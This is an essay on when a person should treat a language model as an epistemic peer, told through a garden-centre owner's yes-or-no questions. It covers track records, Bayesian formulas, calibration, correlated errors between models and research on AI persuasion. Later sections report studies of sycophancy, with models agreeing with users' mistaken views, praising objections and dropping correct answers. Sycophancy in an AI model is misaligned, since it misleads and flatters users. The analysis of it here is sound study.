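Rosa runs a garden centre, where customers ask her yes-or-no questions all day, such as whether a plant is poisonous to dogs or whether a fig will survive the winter against a particular wall. She has started putting the same questions to a language model. When they disagree, she mainly wants to know which of them is more likely to be right, and she can estimate that from how often each has been right before. Comparing their evidence could take her weeks and still not settle the question, because the evidence is so different.

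### The track-record argument

The best argument that a model can be someone's peer, which Majszak and Sartori make in their reply to Boisseau, relies on counts like Rosa's. According to *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, they hold that a machine's authority depends on whether it is reliable enough in the relevant field to justify trusting its results, and that its differences from people are not enough to rule it out. If a person and a machine disagree, the machine can count as a source of comparable competence because of how consistently it has been right.

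The argument doesn't require models to resemble people, because any extra mistakes caused by a lack of understanding should show up in their track record.

A model's weaknesses will show up in its record only if the record covers the right questions. Rosa knows roughly why her colleague Piet is good with roses, so she can guess that he will also be good with other shrubs but not with pond fish. She knows much less about why the model does well, so she is less able to predict where it will stop doing well. This doesn't defeat Majszak and Sartori's argument, since a person's record has limits too, but it does mean that a good record justifies trusting a model only on questions like those it has already answered.

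A party's track record also depends on which questions they get. If customers look up the easy ones themselves and bring Rosa the hard ones, she might be right 80% of the time while a model that answers everything is right 90% of the time, and she could still be the better judge. To compare the two fairly, she has to give the model the same questions she answers.

### The chance that the model is right in a dispute

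Suppose Rosa does this and finds that she is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one of them is wrong, the other is neither more nor less likely to be wrong. If *a* is Rosa's accuracy and *b* is the model's, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Out of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | ab | 72 |
| Only the model right | b(1 − a) | 18 |
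| Only Rosa right | a(1 − b) | 8 |
| Both wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 2 |

On a yes-or-no question, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. That happens on 26 of the 100 questions, and the model is right on 18 of the 26, or about 69%. The general formula is:

P(model is right, given that they disagree) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is always 0.5. Two judges who are each right 60% of the time are peers in Elga's sense, and so are two who are each right 99% of the time.

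Before consulting the model, Rosa should be 80% confident in a typical answer. If the model disagrees, her confidence should fall to 31%, and if it agrees, her confidence should rise to 97%. Even a less reliable judge than Rosa should change her confidence a little. If the model were right only 60% of the time, its disagreement should lower her confidence from 80% to about 73%.

The formula is easier to use with odds. Rosa's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the model's are 9 to 1, so in a dispute the odds favour the model by 9 to 4. Small differences in accuracy therefore matter a lot between very accurate judges. If one is right 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) and the other 99.9% (999 to 1), the better one will be right in about 91% of their disputes. If one is right 50% of the time and the other 60%, the better one will be right in only 60% of them. Two judges who both score above 99%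 on a test may therefore be far from peers.

When a question has more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong and still disagree. If customers ask Rosa questions such as which of twenty shrubs will do best in a dry corner, and she and the model never choose the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 28 questions out of 100. The model will be right on 18 of these (64%), Rosa on 8 (29%), and neither on 2 (7%).

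The formula also fails if the two parties tend to be wrong about the same questions. Rosa can avoid this by skipping the formula and counting how often each party was right in their actual disagreements, as Clara and Dev did with their bees.

### How the choice of domain changes the rating

Rosa's customers ask two main kinds of question. Some call for recalling a fact, such as whether a plant is poisonous. Others are practical questions about local conditions, such as whether a fig will survive in a particular garden. Suppose that she gets equal numbers of each, and that she and the model turn out to have these records:

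| | Recall | Local practical | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 98% | 72% | 85% |
| Rosa's accuracy | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| Chance that the model is right in a dispute | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Rosa and the model are not peers on either kind of question, though they look like perfect peers when all questions are counted together. Overall, each is right 85% of the time and in half of their disputes. But the model is almost certainly right when they disagree about whether a plant is poisonous, and Rosa is almost certainly right when they disagree about the fig.

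Rosa would be much less accurate if she treated the model as a peer on everything. If she always went with her own answer, or always with the model's, she would be right 85% of the time. If she went with the model's answer on recall questions and her own on local questions, she would be right 98% of the time.

Some questions belong to more than one kind. If a customer asks whether it is safe to plant a yew hedge beside a field on Mill Lane, the answer depends on whether yew is poisonous to horses and whether the horses can reach over the fence. Rosa should ask the model about the first and rely on herself for the second.

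Pasnau recommends dividing subjects as finely as one's information allows, but finer divisions leave fewer answers in each. Suppose the model has answered ten questions about figs and got nine right. Its true accuracy on figs could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If Rosa's accuracy is 80%, the chance that the model is right in their next dispute about a fig could be anywhere from 27% to 92%, which is hardly more useful to her than no record. If the model had got 90 right out of 100, the plausible range would narrow to about 83% to 94%.

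With a person, Rosa could fill such gaps by looking at related subjects. This works less well with models. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* credits the term "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy says a person's abilities tend to develop together, whereas a model can be excellent at one task and terrible at another that looks no harder. In 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, several chatbots told a software engineer to walk when he said he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive.

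Newer models may well get the car question right, but people still have trouble predicting where the next such failure will be. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, says that every technology is good at some things and bad at others. People know not to open a soup can with a hammer, but with AI, Gans says, "we don't know which is which".

### How reliable models are in different fields

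No single figure describes how reliable language models are, even on plain facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked claims that people and AI models made while arguing about British policy. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. The people included champion debaters whom the researchers had paid to study the issues for about eight hours, so the better models were more accurate than well-prepared people. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, and models may be more careful when they are just answering a question.

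In mathematics, the best models are now well ahead of almost everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. We can't tell from one famous proof how often a model slips on an ordinary sum, but it would be strange for Ana to count such a model as only her equal in mathematics. Her rating of the model's reliability also matters less here, because the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who doubts the result can run the check without having to judge how trustworthy its author is.

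Forecasting offers the most direct comparison between people and AI systems, because everyone answers before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which scores predictions about world events. In an Arabic-language column, the economist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives these scores, where superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments:

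| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

By these scores, the best AI forecasters are peers of the best human ones, and an untuned language model is roughly the peer of an ordinary person. Someone who reads that AI has caught up with superforecasters and then asks a free chatbot about the next election may be consulting a much weaker forecaster than the ones they read about. The specialised systems are language models too, but their developers have added a lot to them. Some combine models from several companies, which investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer, and some use paywalled data.

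Tournament results support the same conclusion. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, warns in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournaments like this are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

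The same forecaster used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. He now thinks this matters less, because people often rely on judgment when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI forecaster can do the analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. If he is right, people sometimes use experience in place of work that a model can do, and in those cases the model loses little accuracy by lacking experience.

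Even within forecasting, how reliable AI is compared with people depends on the kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. But the experts at the Institute thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse at these than the average smart person. This weakness matters for advice, because deciding what to do usually means asking what would happen if one did it.

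### Tasks that nobody can easily check

Models seem to be weaker on open-ended tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the result is right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on tasks with verifiable results. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but reviewers also reject many papers by people, so it doesn't show that the agents did worse than a typical researcher. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

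Language models are stronger in coding and math partly because they are trained on tasks with checkable results. Karpathy points out in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that developers have no comparable measure for good writing or business advice, so progress there has been slower.

This creates a problem for the track-record argument. People have records for models mainly on questions with checkable answers, and developers can train models most effectively on those same questions. A model's record therefore tends to make it look better at everything else than it is. If the model is right about 95% of Rosa's factual questions, she has little reason to expect it to do as well when she asks it to redesign the garden centre. Her own record on factual questions is also a poor guide to her talent for design, but nobody has trained her specifically on the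 questions that are easiest to mark.

### When the dispute is about a probability

Rosa and the model can disagree even if both predict that the fig will survive, because she gives it a 60% chance and the model gives it 90%. To decide how seriously to take the 90%, she needs to know how well calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If only 75% of plants survive when the model gives them a 90% chance, Rosa should read its 90% as 75%.

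A forecaster needs more than good calibration to be useful. If 60% of the fig trees in an area survive the winter, a model that gives every tree a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a gardener decide which ones to wrap. A good forecaster must also give higher chances to the trees that survive than to those that don't, which statisticians call discrimination. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated without being peers, because one may discriminate better.

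AI forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists overconfidence and occasional mistakes in applying probability among their faults, and adds that people have the same faults. A system's confidence is least informative when its input is unlike anything in its training. In 2015, researchers showed images of random static to a system that recognised objects in photographs, and it labelled one of them a robin with more than 99.5% certainty. That system was not a language model, but its mistake gives Rosa good reason not to trust a stated 99% on an unusual question unless she has seen how often such answers are right.

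Rosa's confidence also matters. She may be right 80% of the time overall but 97% of the time when she feels certain. If the model's usual accuracy is 90%, the formula gives it only a 22% chance of being right when it contradicts something she is certain about. But the questions she feels certain about are probably easy, and the model may also do better than usual on them. She should therefore compare her 97% with the model's accuracy on those same questions. If that is also 97%, they are peers on those questions, even though she feels certain.

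### How quickly a record goes out of date

Elga's friends have years to learn each other's abilities, but a model may not be around that long. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), the forecasting platform behind the Cup, launched a test of AI forecasters and reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead. It projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. By July 2026, AI forecasters had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The two tests use different questions and people, so the ForecastBench result doesn't prove the projection wrong. But anyone who still relied on the February report in the autumn would probably have rated the best AI forecasters too low.

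An older model's record doesn't set a minimum for newer ones, because newer models aren't always better at everything. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness the blogger thought models had outgrown. A user who had learned to trust an earlier model with vague instructions would have to learn again how far to trust this one.

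Building a new record takes time. Suppose Rosa wants to tell a model that is right in 69% of their disputes from one that is right in half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she needs about 50 disputes, or about 200 questions if they disagree on 26 of every 100. She could check 200 answers about poisonous plants in a few weeks, but to check 200 answers about winter survival she has to wait for spring, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. When answers take this long to check, she will usually have to rely on the records of older models or on other people's tests on similar questions.

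### Why people misjudge who is a peer

Most people who use a model keep no record and go by their impression of it. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that such impressions are too unreliable to support the advice philosophers give about peers. King thinks people rarely meet the conditions for being peers. Betts adds that even if two people did meet them, neither should be confident of having recognised the other as a peer, because cognitive biases distort how people rate themselves and others. People also cannot find these biases by examining their own thinking.

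Betts discusses halo and horns effects, in which one good or bad trait influences a person's whole opinion of someone. Rosa may assume that a language model is careful with facts because its prose is fluent and well organised. Or she may hear about the chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop and conclude that no model can be trusted with anything. Karpathy describes a version of this among people who argue about AI. Some have tried only a free chatbot and remember its silly mistakes, while others use the best models for professional programming. Each group may be right about the models it has used.

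Modest errors in estimating reliability can change which party a person believes. Rosa is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, so the model should be right in 69% of their disputes. If she overrates herself by ten percentage points and underrates the model by ten, she will estimate 31% instead and keep her own answer in every dispute.

A written record helps, but Betts also discusses how confirmation bias affects the way people read track records. Rosa might look up the answer only when the model contradicts her, and stop looking as soon as she finds a website that agrees with her. If she predicted that a fig would survive, and it dies back to the ground and sprouts again in June, she might count that as survival because it makes her right. She can guard against this by writing down both answers before the outcome is known and asking Piet to judge the results without telling him who predicted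 what.

Betts concludes that people who want to resolve real disagreements should look for advice outside the literature on peers. That seems too pessimistic for Rosa's questions, since counting who was right can correct the errors that worry Betts. The argument is stronger for disagreements over cherished beliefs, which are Betts's subject, because people rarely count who was right about those and have more reason to want the count to favour them.

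### Why a convincing argument is weak evidence of accuracy

Rosa can also misjudge the model's reliability if she goes by how well it argues in the dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Champion debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7.

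The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims it made. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

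The study shows why Rosa shouldn't raise her rating of a model because it argued well. A convincing argument is evidence that the model is right only if the model is more likely to produce one when it is right than when it is wrong. If it would convince her 90% of the time whether it was right or wrong, being convinced gives her no evidence about which of them is right. The study doesn't show that the AI led people away from the truth, since the disputes were about policies on which there may be no agreed right answer. Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

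Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that where extra training and changes to the instructions made language models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

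Rosa can still learn from the model's argument if she can check it. If the argument is that the customer's wall faces north, she can look at a map, and what she finds may change her mind about the fig, however reliable she thinks the model is. If the argument consists of thirty facts about the cold tolerance of figs and she can check none of them, she should give the model's answer about as much weight as a plain yes or no from it.

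## Answers that depend on the user or on other models

Rosa thinks the brown patches on a customer's box hedge are box blight, a fungal disease. She asks two language models separately, "This is box blight, isn't it?", and both agree. Their answers may not add two independent opinions to hers, because the models may have agreed only because she told them what she thought, or they may share a mistake. Her earlier figures, 97% confidence when a model agrees and 31% when it disagrees, were based on the assumption that errors are independent.

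### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. One likely cause is the stage of post-training in which people compare answers. Developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters might prefer them because an agreeable answer can feel more supportive, or because the raters share the user's misconception and mistake the wrong answer for the right one.

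In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer depends on its old probability and its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a model initially agrees with some false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and agreeing answers score high enough for training to multiply those odds by 4. The model will then agree half the time. If developers double β, the original odds are multiplied by 16 instead, and the model will agree 80% of the time. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 4% at the original β, so solid knowledge gives some protection.

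Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on approval can also make a model more willing to correct people, if the raters reward correction.

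### Why users don't notice

Users seem to like sycophantic answers as much as raters do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on personal quarrels. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds.

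In both experiments, people who got sycophantic replies thought they were more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other participants did.

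The second experiment probably overstates the harm compared with a neutral adviser, because the researchers had told the other model to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Some of the one-point gap may come from people conceding to a critic. In the later version, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people. Telling them that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of who was right.

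If Rosa judges models by how good their answers seem, she will therefore tend to overrate the ones that agree with her most.

### What models do when a user objects

Rosa might try to test a model by objecting to its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues did this systematically in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026). They had 14 models answer 210 questions, challenged the answers in one of six ways with mild, medium or strong wording, and recorded how each model responded. The study covered 2,310 scenarios and collected 32,340 replies from the models.

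| Challenge | What it disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence | Whether the claim has any support | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether experts would accept the answer | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
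| Role | The model's right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is safe | "That advice could cause real harm." |

The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet they validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by praising the objection, and apologised in 33%. They left the claim unchanged in 59% of the replies where they apologised. One model told the user "You are right!", apologised for its error, and repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Rosa can't tell from an apology whether a model has changed its answer, so she has to compare the two answers.

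Models differed widely in how often they dropped a claim when challenged. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. More capable models were not reliably firmer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claims far less often than average and a small Qwen model far more often. The effect of each kind of challenge also varied by model. When the user said the answer was false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than it usually did, while the small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often than usual.

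About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so dropping one was nearly always a mistake. It is less clear whether models should have kept their original advice. When a model that had suggested painkillers for frequent migraines told the user to see a doctor instead, the researchers counted the claim as dropped, but seeing a doctor may well be better advice.

### Conciliation and capitulation

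On a conciliatory view, a model should become less confident in its answer when Rosa disagrees. On Rosa's earlier figures, its confidence should fall from 90% to 69%, so it should still favour its own answer but say so less firmly. If it switches to hers because she wrote "No, it's blight", it has capitulated, since it has treated her as a better judge than itself.

If Rosa repeats her view in stronger words, the model should not change its answer any further, because she has given no new evidence about the hedge. But it may be right to change its answer completely if she adds that the stems have black streaks, which are typical of box blight. The model should shift its answer as far as the evidence supports, and a fairly reliable person's disagreement is part of that evidence. Since a model usually has little information about how reliable its user is, even a well-designed one will sometimes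 shift too far or not far enough.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is this useful process gone wrong. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from a more reliable source, as they should. They also followed users too readily, but it made little difference whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models gave the user's claim too much weight and were not just saying what would please the reader. Training on approval could still have taught them to overweight users' claims.

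The same study shows why a low rate of sycophancy is not enough. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently trustworthy source, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much harder to correct. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, and the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. As *SWAY* (2026) points out, a model that ignored everything users told it would do well on a test for sycophancy without being trustworthy.

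### What agreement is worth once the model knows your view

Out of 100 questions, Rosa and an independent model would agree on 74, and she would be right on 72 of those (97%). If she states her answer first, and the model adopts her answer on half of the 26 questions where it would have disagreed, they agree on 13 more. She is right on 4 of these, and the model would have been right on the other 9. They now agree on 87 questions, and she is right on 76 of them (87%).

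So the model's agreement should raise her confidence from 80% to only 87%, not 97%. If the model always gave way, its agreement would leave her at 80%. When it does still disagree, its disagreement is as strong evidence as before, because it is right on 9 of those 13 questions, which is the same 69%. This assumes that it gives way equally often whether she is right or wrong. If it mostly gives way when it is unsure, she should take its remaining objections even more seriously.

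*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far models follow a user who offers no new evidence. It tests 18 models on 349 claims, using more than 11,000 prompts that sound convinced, doubtful or neutral. A score of 20 means that a model's expressed confidence moves a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log odds. The table gives the scores for four leading models in August 2026. The percentages show how much confidence a model with each score would express to a user who sounds 90% sure, if it expressed 50% confidence to an undecided user.

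| Model | When the user asks a question | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 (51%) | +19 (60%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 (54%) | +18 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 (59%) | +65 (81%) |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 (65%) | +70 (82%) |

Other AI models estimated the confidence in each prompt and answer. The choice of estimating model somewhat affected the size of the scores but hardly changed the rankings. All 18 models followed the user more when carrying out a task than when answering a question. If Rosa asks for a sign warning customers about the blight on a hedge, a model may write it without questioning whether the hedge has blight, even if it would have questioned the diagnosis had she asked about it.

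### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking a second model doesn't help much if it is wrong about the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. On a set of tests called Helm, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a set from Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

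Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this overlap may come from the test questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and people choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also be marked wrong together for giving the right answer.

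Newer studies also find strong dependence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason, because adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among leading models on this test.

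Different language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though they were answering different questions.

### Whether dependent opinions count

Philosophers were arguing about dependent opinions before anyone could consult a chatbot. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman discusses a novice who has to choose between two experts and notices that one has more supporters. He argues that the supporters add nothing if they would believe whatever their expert believes. Imagine a guru with a hundred devoted followers. They will agree with him if he is right, and they are just as certain to agree with him if he is wrong:

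P(a follower agrees, given that the guru is right) / P(a follower agrees, given that the guru is wrong) = 1/1 = 1

This is the likelihood ratio by which Elena multiplied her odds when she learned something new about her landlord. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, however many followers there are. A follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

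Jennifer Lackey replies in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people can depend on a source without following it blindly. They may have good reasons for choosing it, watch for signs that it has gone wrong, and be ready to defend what they believe. Suppose Rosa's colleague Piet gets all his diagnoses from a botanist who is right 90% of the time, but would reject 5% of her correct diagnoses and 40% of her mistaken ones. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so it raises the odds that the botanist is right from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1, or from 90% to about 93%.

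Goldman can accept this, because Piet passes Goldman's test for adding evidence. The harder case is a follower who can't assess a diagnosis at all but chose his botanist carefully. On Lackey's view, this follower's belief can add weight too. It does give Rosa a reason to think the botanist is reliable. But if Rosa already knows the botanist's record, the follower's choice gives her no further evidence about the hedge, so Goldman seems right about that case.

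Two language models are usually somewhere between a guru's follower and an independent judge. They don't copy each other's answers, but they may have learned the same mistakes from overlapping text. One can estimate how many independent judges a group is worth from its size, *n*, and the average correlation between its members' errors, *ρ*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. At their average correlation of 0.39, adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. Each additional dependent opinion therefore still counts, but for less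 than the one before it.

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, not how accurate a majority vote will be. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a wrong one.

### Two models with accuracies of 80% and 90%

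Suppose Rosa puts yes-or-no questions to an older model that is right 80% of the time and a newer one that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 2 questions out of 100. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 8, which is an error correlation of 0.5, slightly lower than Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models. Their individual accuracies stay the same, but the other outcomes change:

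| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the newer model right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the older model right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| **Chance that an agreed answer is right** | 72/74 = 97% | 78/86 = 91% |
| **Chance that the newer model is right when they disagree** | 18/26 = 69% | 12/14 = 86% |

When the models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because they agree on more wrong answers. Disagreement is stronger evidence for the answer of the newer, better model, because the older one is now right on only 2 of the questions that the newer one gets wrong.

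Rosa would be 90% confident in the newer model's answer without asking the older one. If their errors are independent, the older model's reply will raise her confidence to 97% if it agrees and lower it to 69% if it disagrees, so it is well worth having. If they share errors to this extent, the figures will be 91% and 86%, and she will side with the newer model either way. Anyone who assumes independence when errors are shared like this will be too confident when the models agree and not confident enough when they disagree.

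### Asking first and checking elsewhere

Rosa can avoid much of the first problem by asking before she says what she thinks. She could upload a photograph and write, "What could cause these patches?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a study in which sycophancy rose as users moved from questions to statements to convictions. Telling the model not to be sycophantic is less reliable, because *SWAY* found that this instruction can make sycophancy worse.

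If she has already given her view, she can start a new conversation with the memory feature off. She can also start one in which she says she suspects drought. If the model agrees with her both when she suggests blight and when she suggests drought, its agreement is very weak evidence about the hedge.

*Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* recommends getting each model's first answer without showing that model the user's view or the other models' answers. This stops one model from copying another in the conversation, but it can't remove mistakes they both learned in training. The paper treats disagreement between models as a sign that something needs checking, but not agreement as proof.

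A check on a factual answer should come from outside the models. A web page that a model wrote may repeat the same error, and so may a colleague who has just asked a chatbot. Rosa can seal a few of the affected leaves in a bag with damp tissue, wait several days and look for the white spores of box blight. The result doesn't depend on what she told the models or on their training data.

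## The view that a model only aggregates what people have written

Two language models can share a mistake because both learned it from the same people's writing. Some researchers think all of a model's answers come from other people in this way. They see a model as more like a library or an opinion poll than a judge, and they think someone who disagrees with it is really disagreeing with the people who wrote its training text.

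Suppose Omar wants to know whether a tent will keep out heavy rain. He has read all forty published reviews, and they leave him 80% confident that it will. He then asks a model that learned from the same reviews, and it answers that the tent is waterproof. If the model merely passes on the reviewers' verdict, its answer adds no evidence to what Omar has already read.

### Models as cultural and social technologies

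Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues give the strongest version of the view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). They compare large models to print and libraries, which give people access to what others know, and to markets and elections, which condense it. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses the decisions of many buyers and sellers into one number, which people can use without knowing how anyone makes the goods. A model condenses text in a similar way, and the result is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out details that nobody can recover from it.

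On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) adds that researchers with the right access can trace a model's output back to individual texts and their authors, so users who think they are dealing with a machine rather than "an assemblage of people" are under an illusion. Shalizi (2025) elsewhere calls models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) similarly holds that people had already worked out the justification for what models pass on.

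If a model only aggregates what people have written, it seems odd to call it anyone's peer. It would be similarly odd for Omar to ask whether a library is his peer when one of its books contradicts him. He would ask how reliable the book's author is.

### Counting the same testimony twice

Let *p* be the claim that the tent will keep out heavy rain, *T* the testimony in the reviews, and *M* the model's output. If the reviews alone determine the output, then:

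P(p | T, M) = P(p | T)

Once Omar has taken account of the reviews, the model's answer should not change his confidence, because it has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of the guru's followers. The randomness in sampling doesn't change this, because it is unrelated to the tent.

Omar should still be 80% confident. If he mistook the model for an independent judge that is right 90% of the time, he would become 97% confident, as Rosa did when such a model agreed with her.

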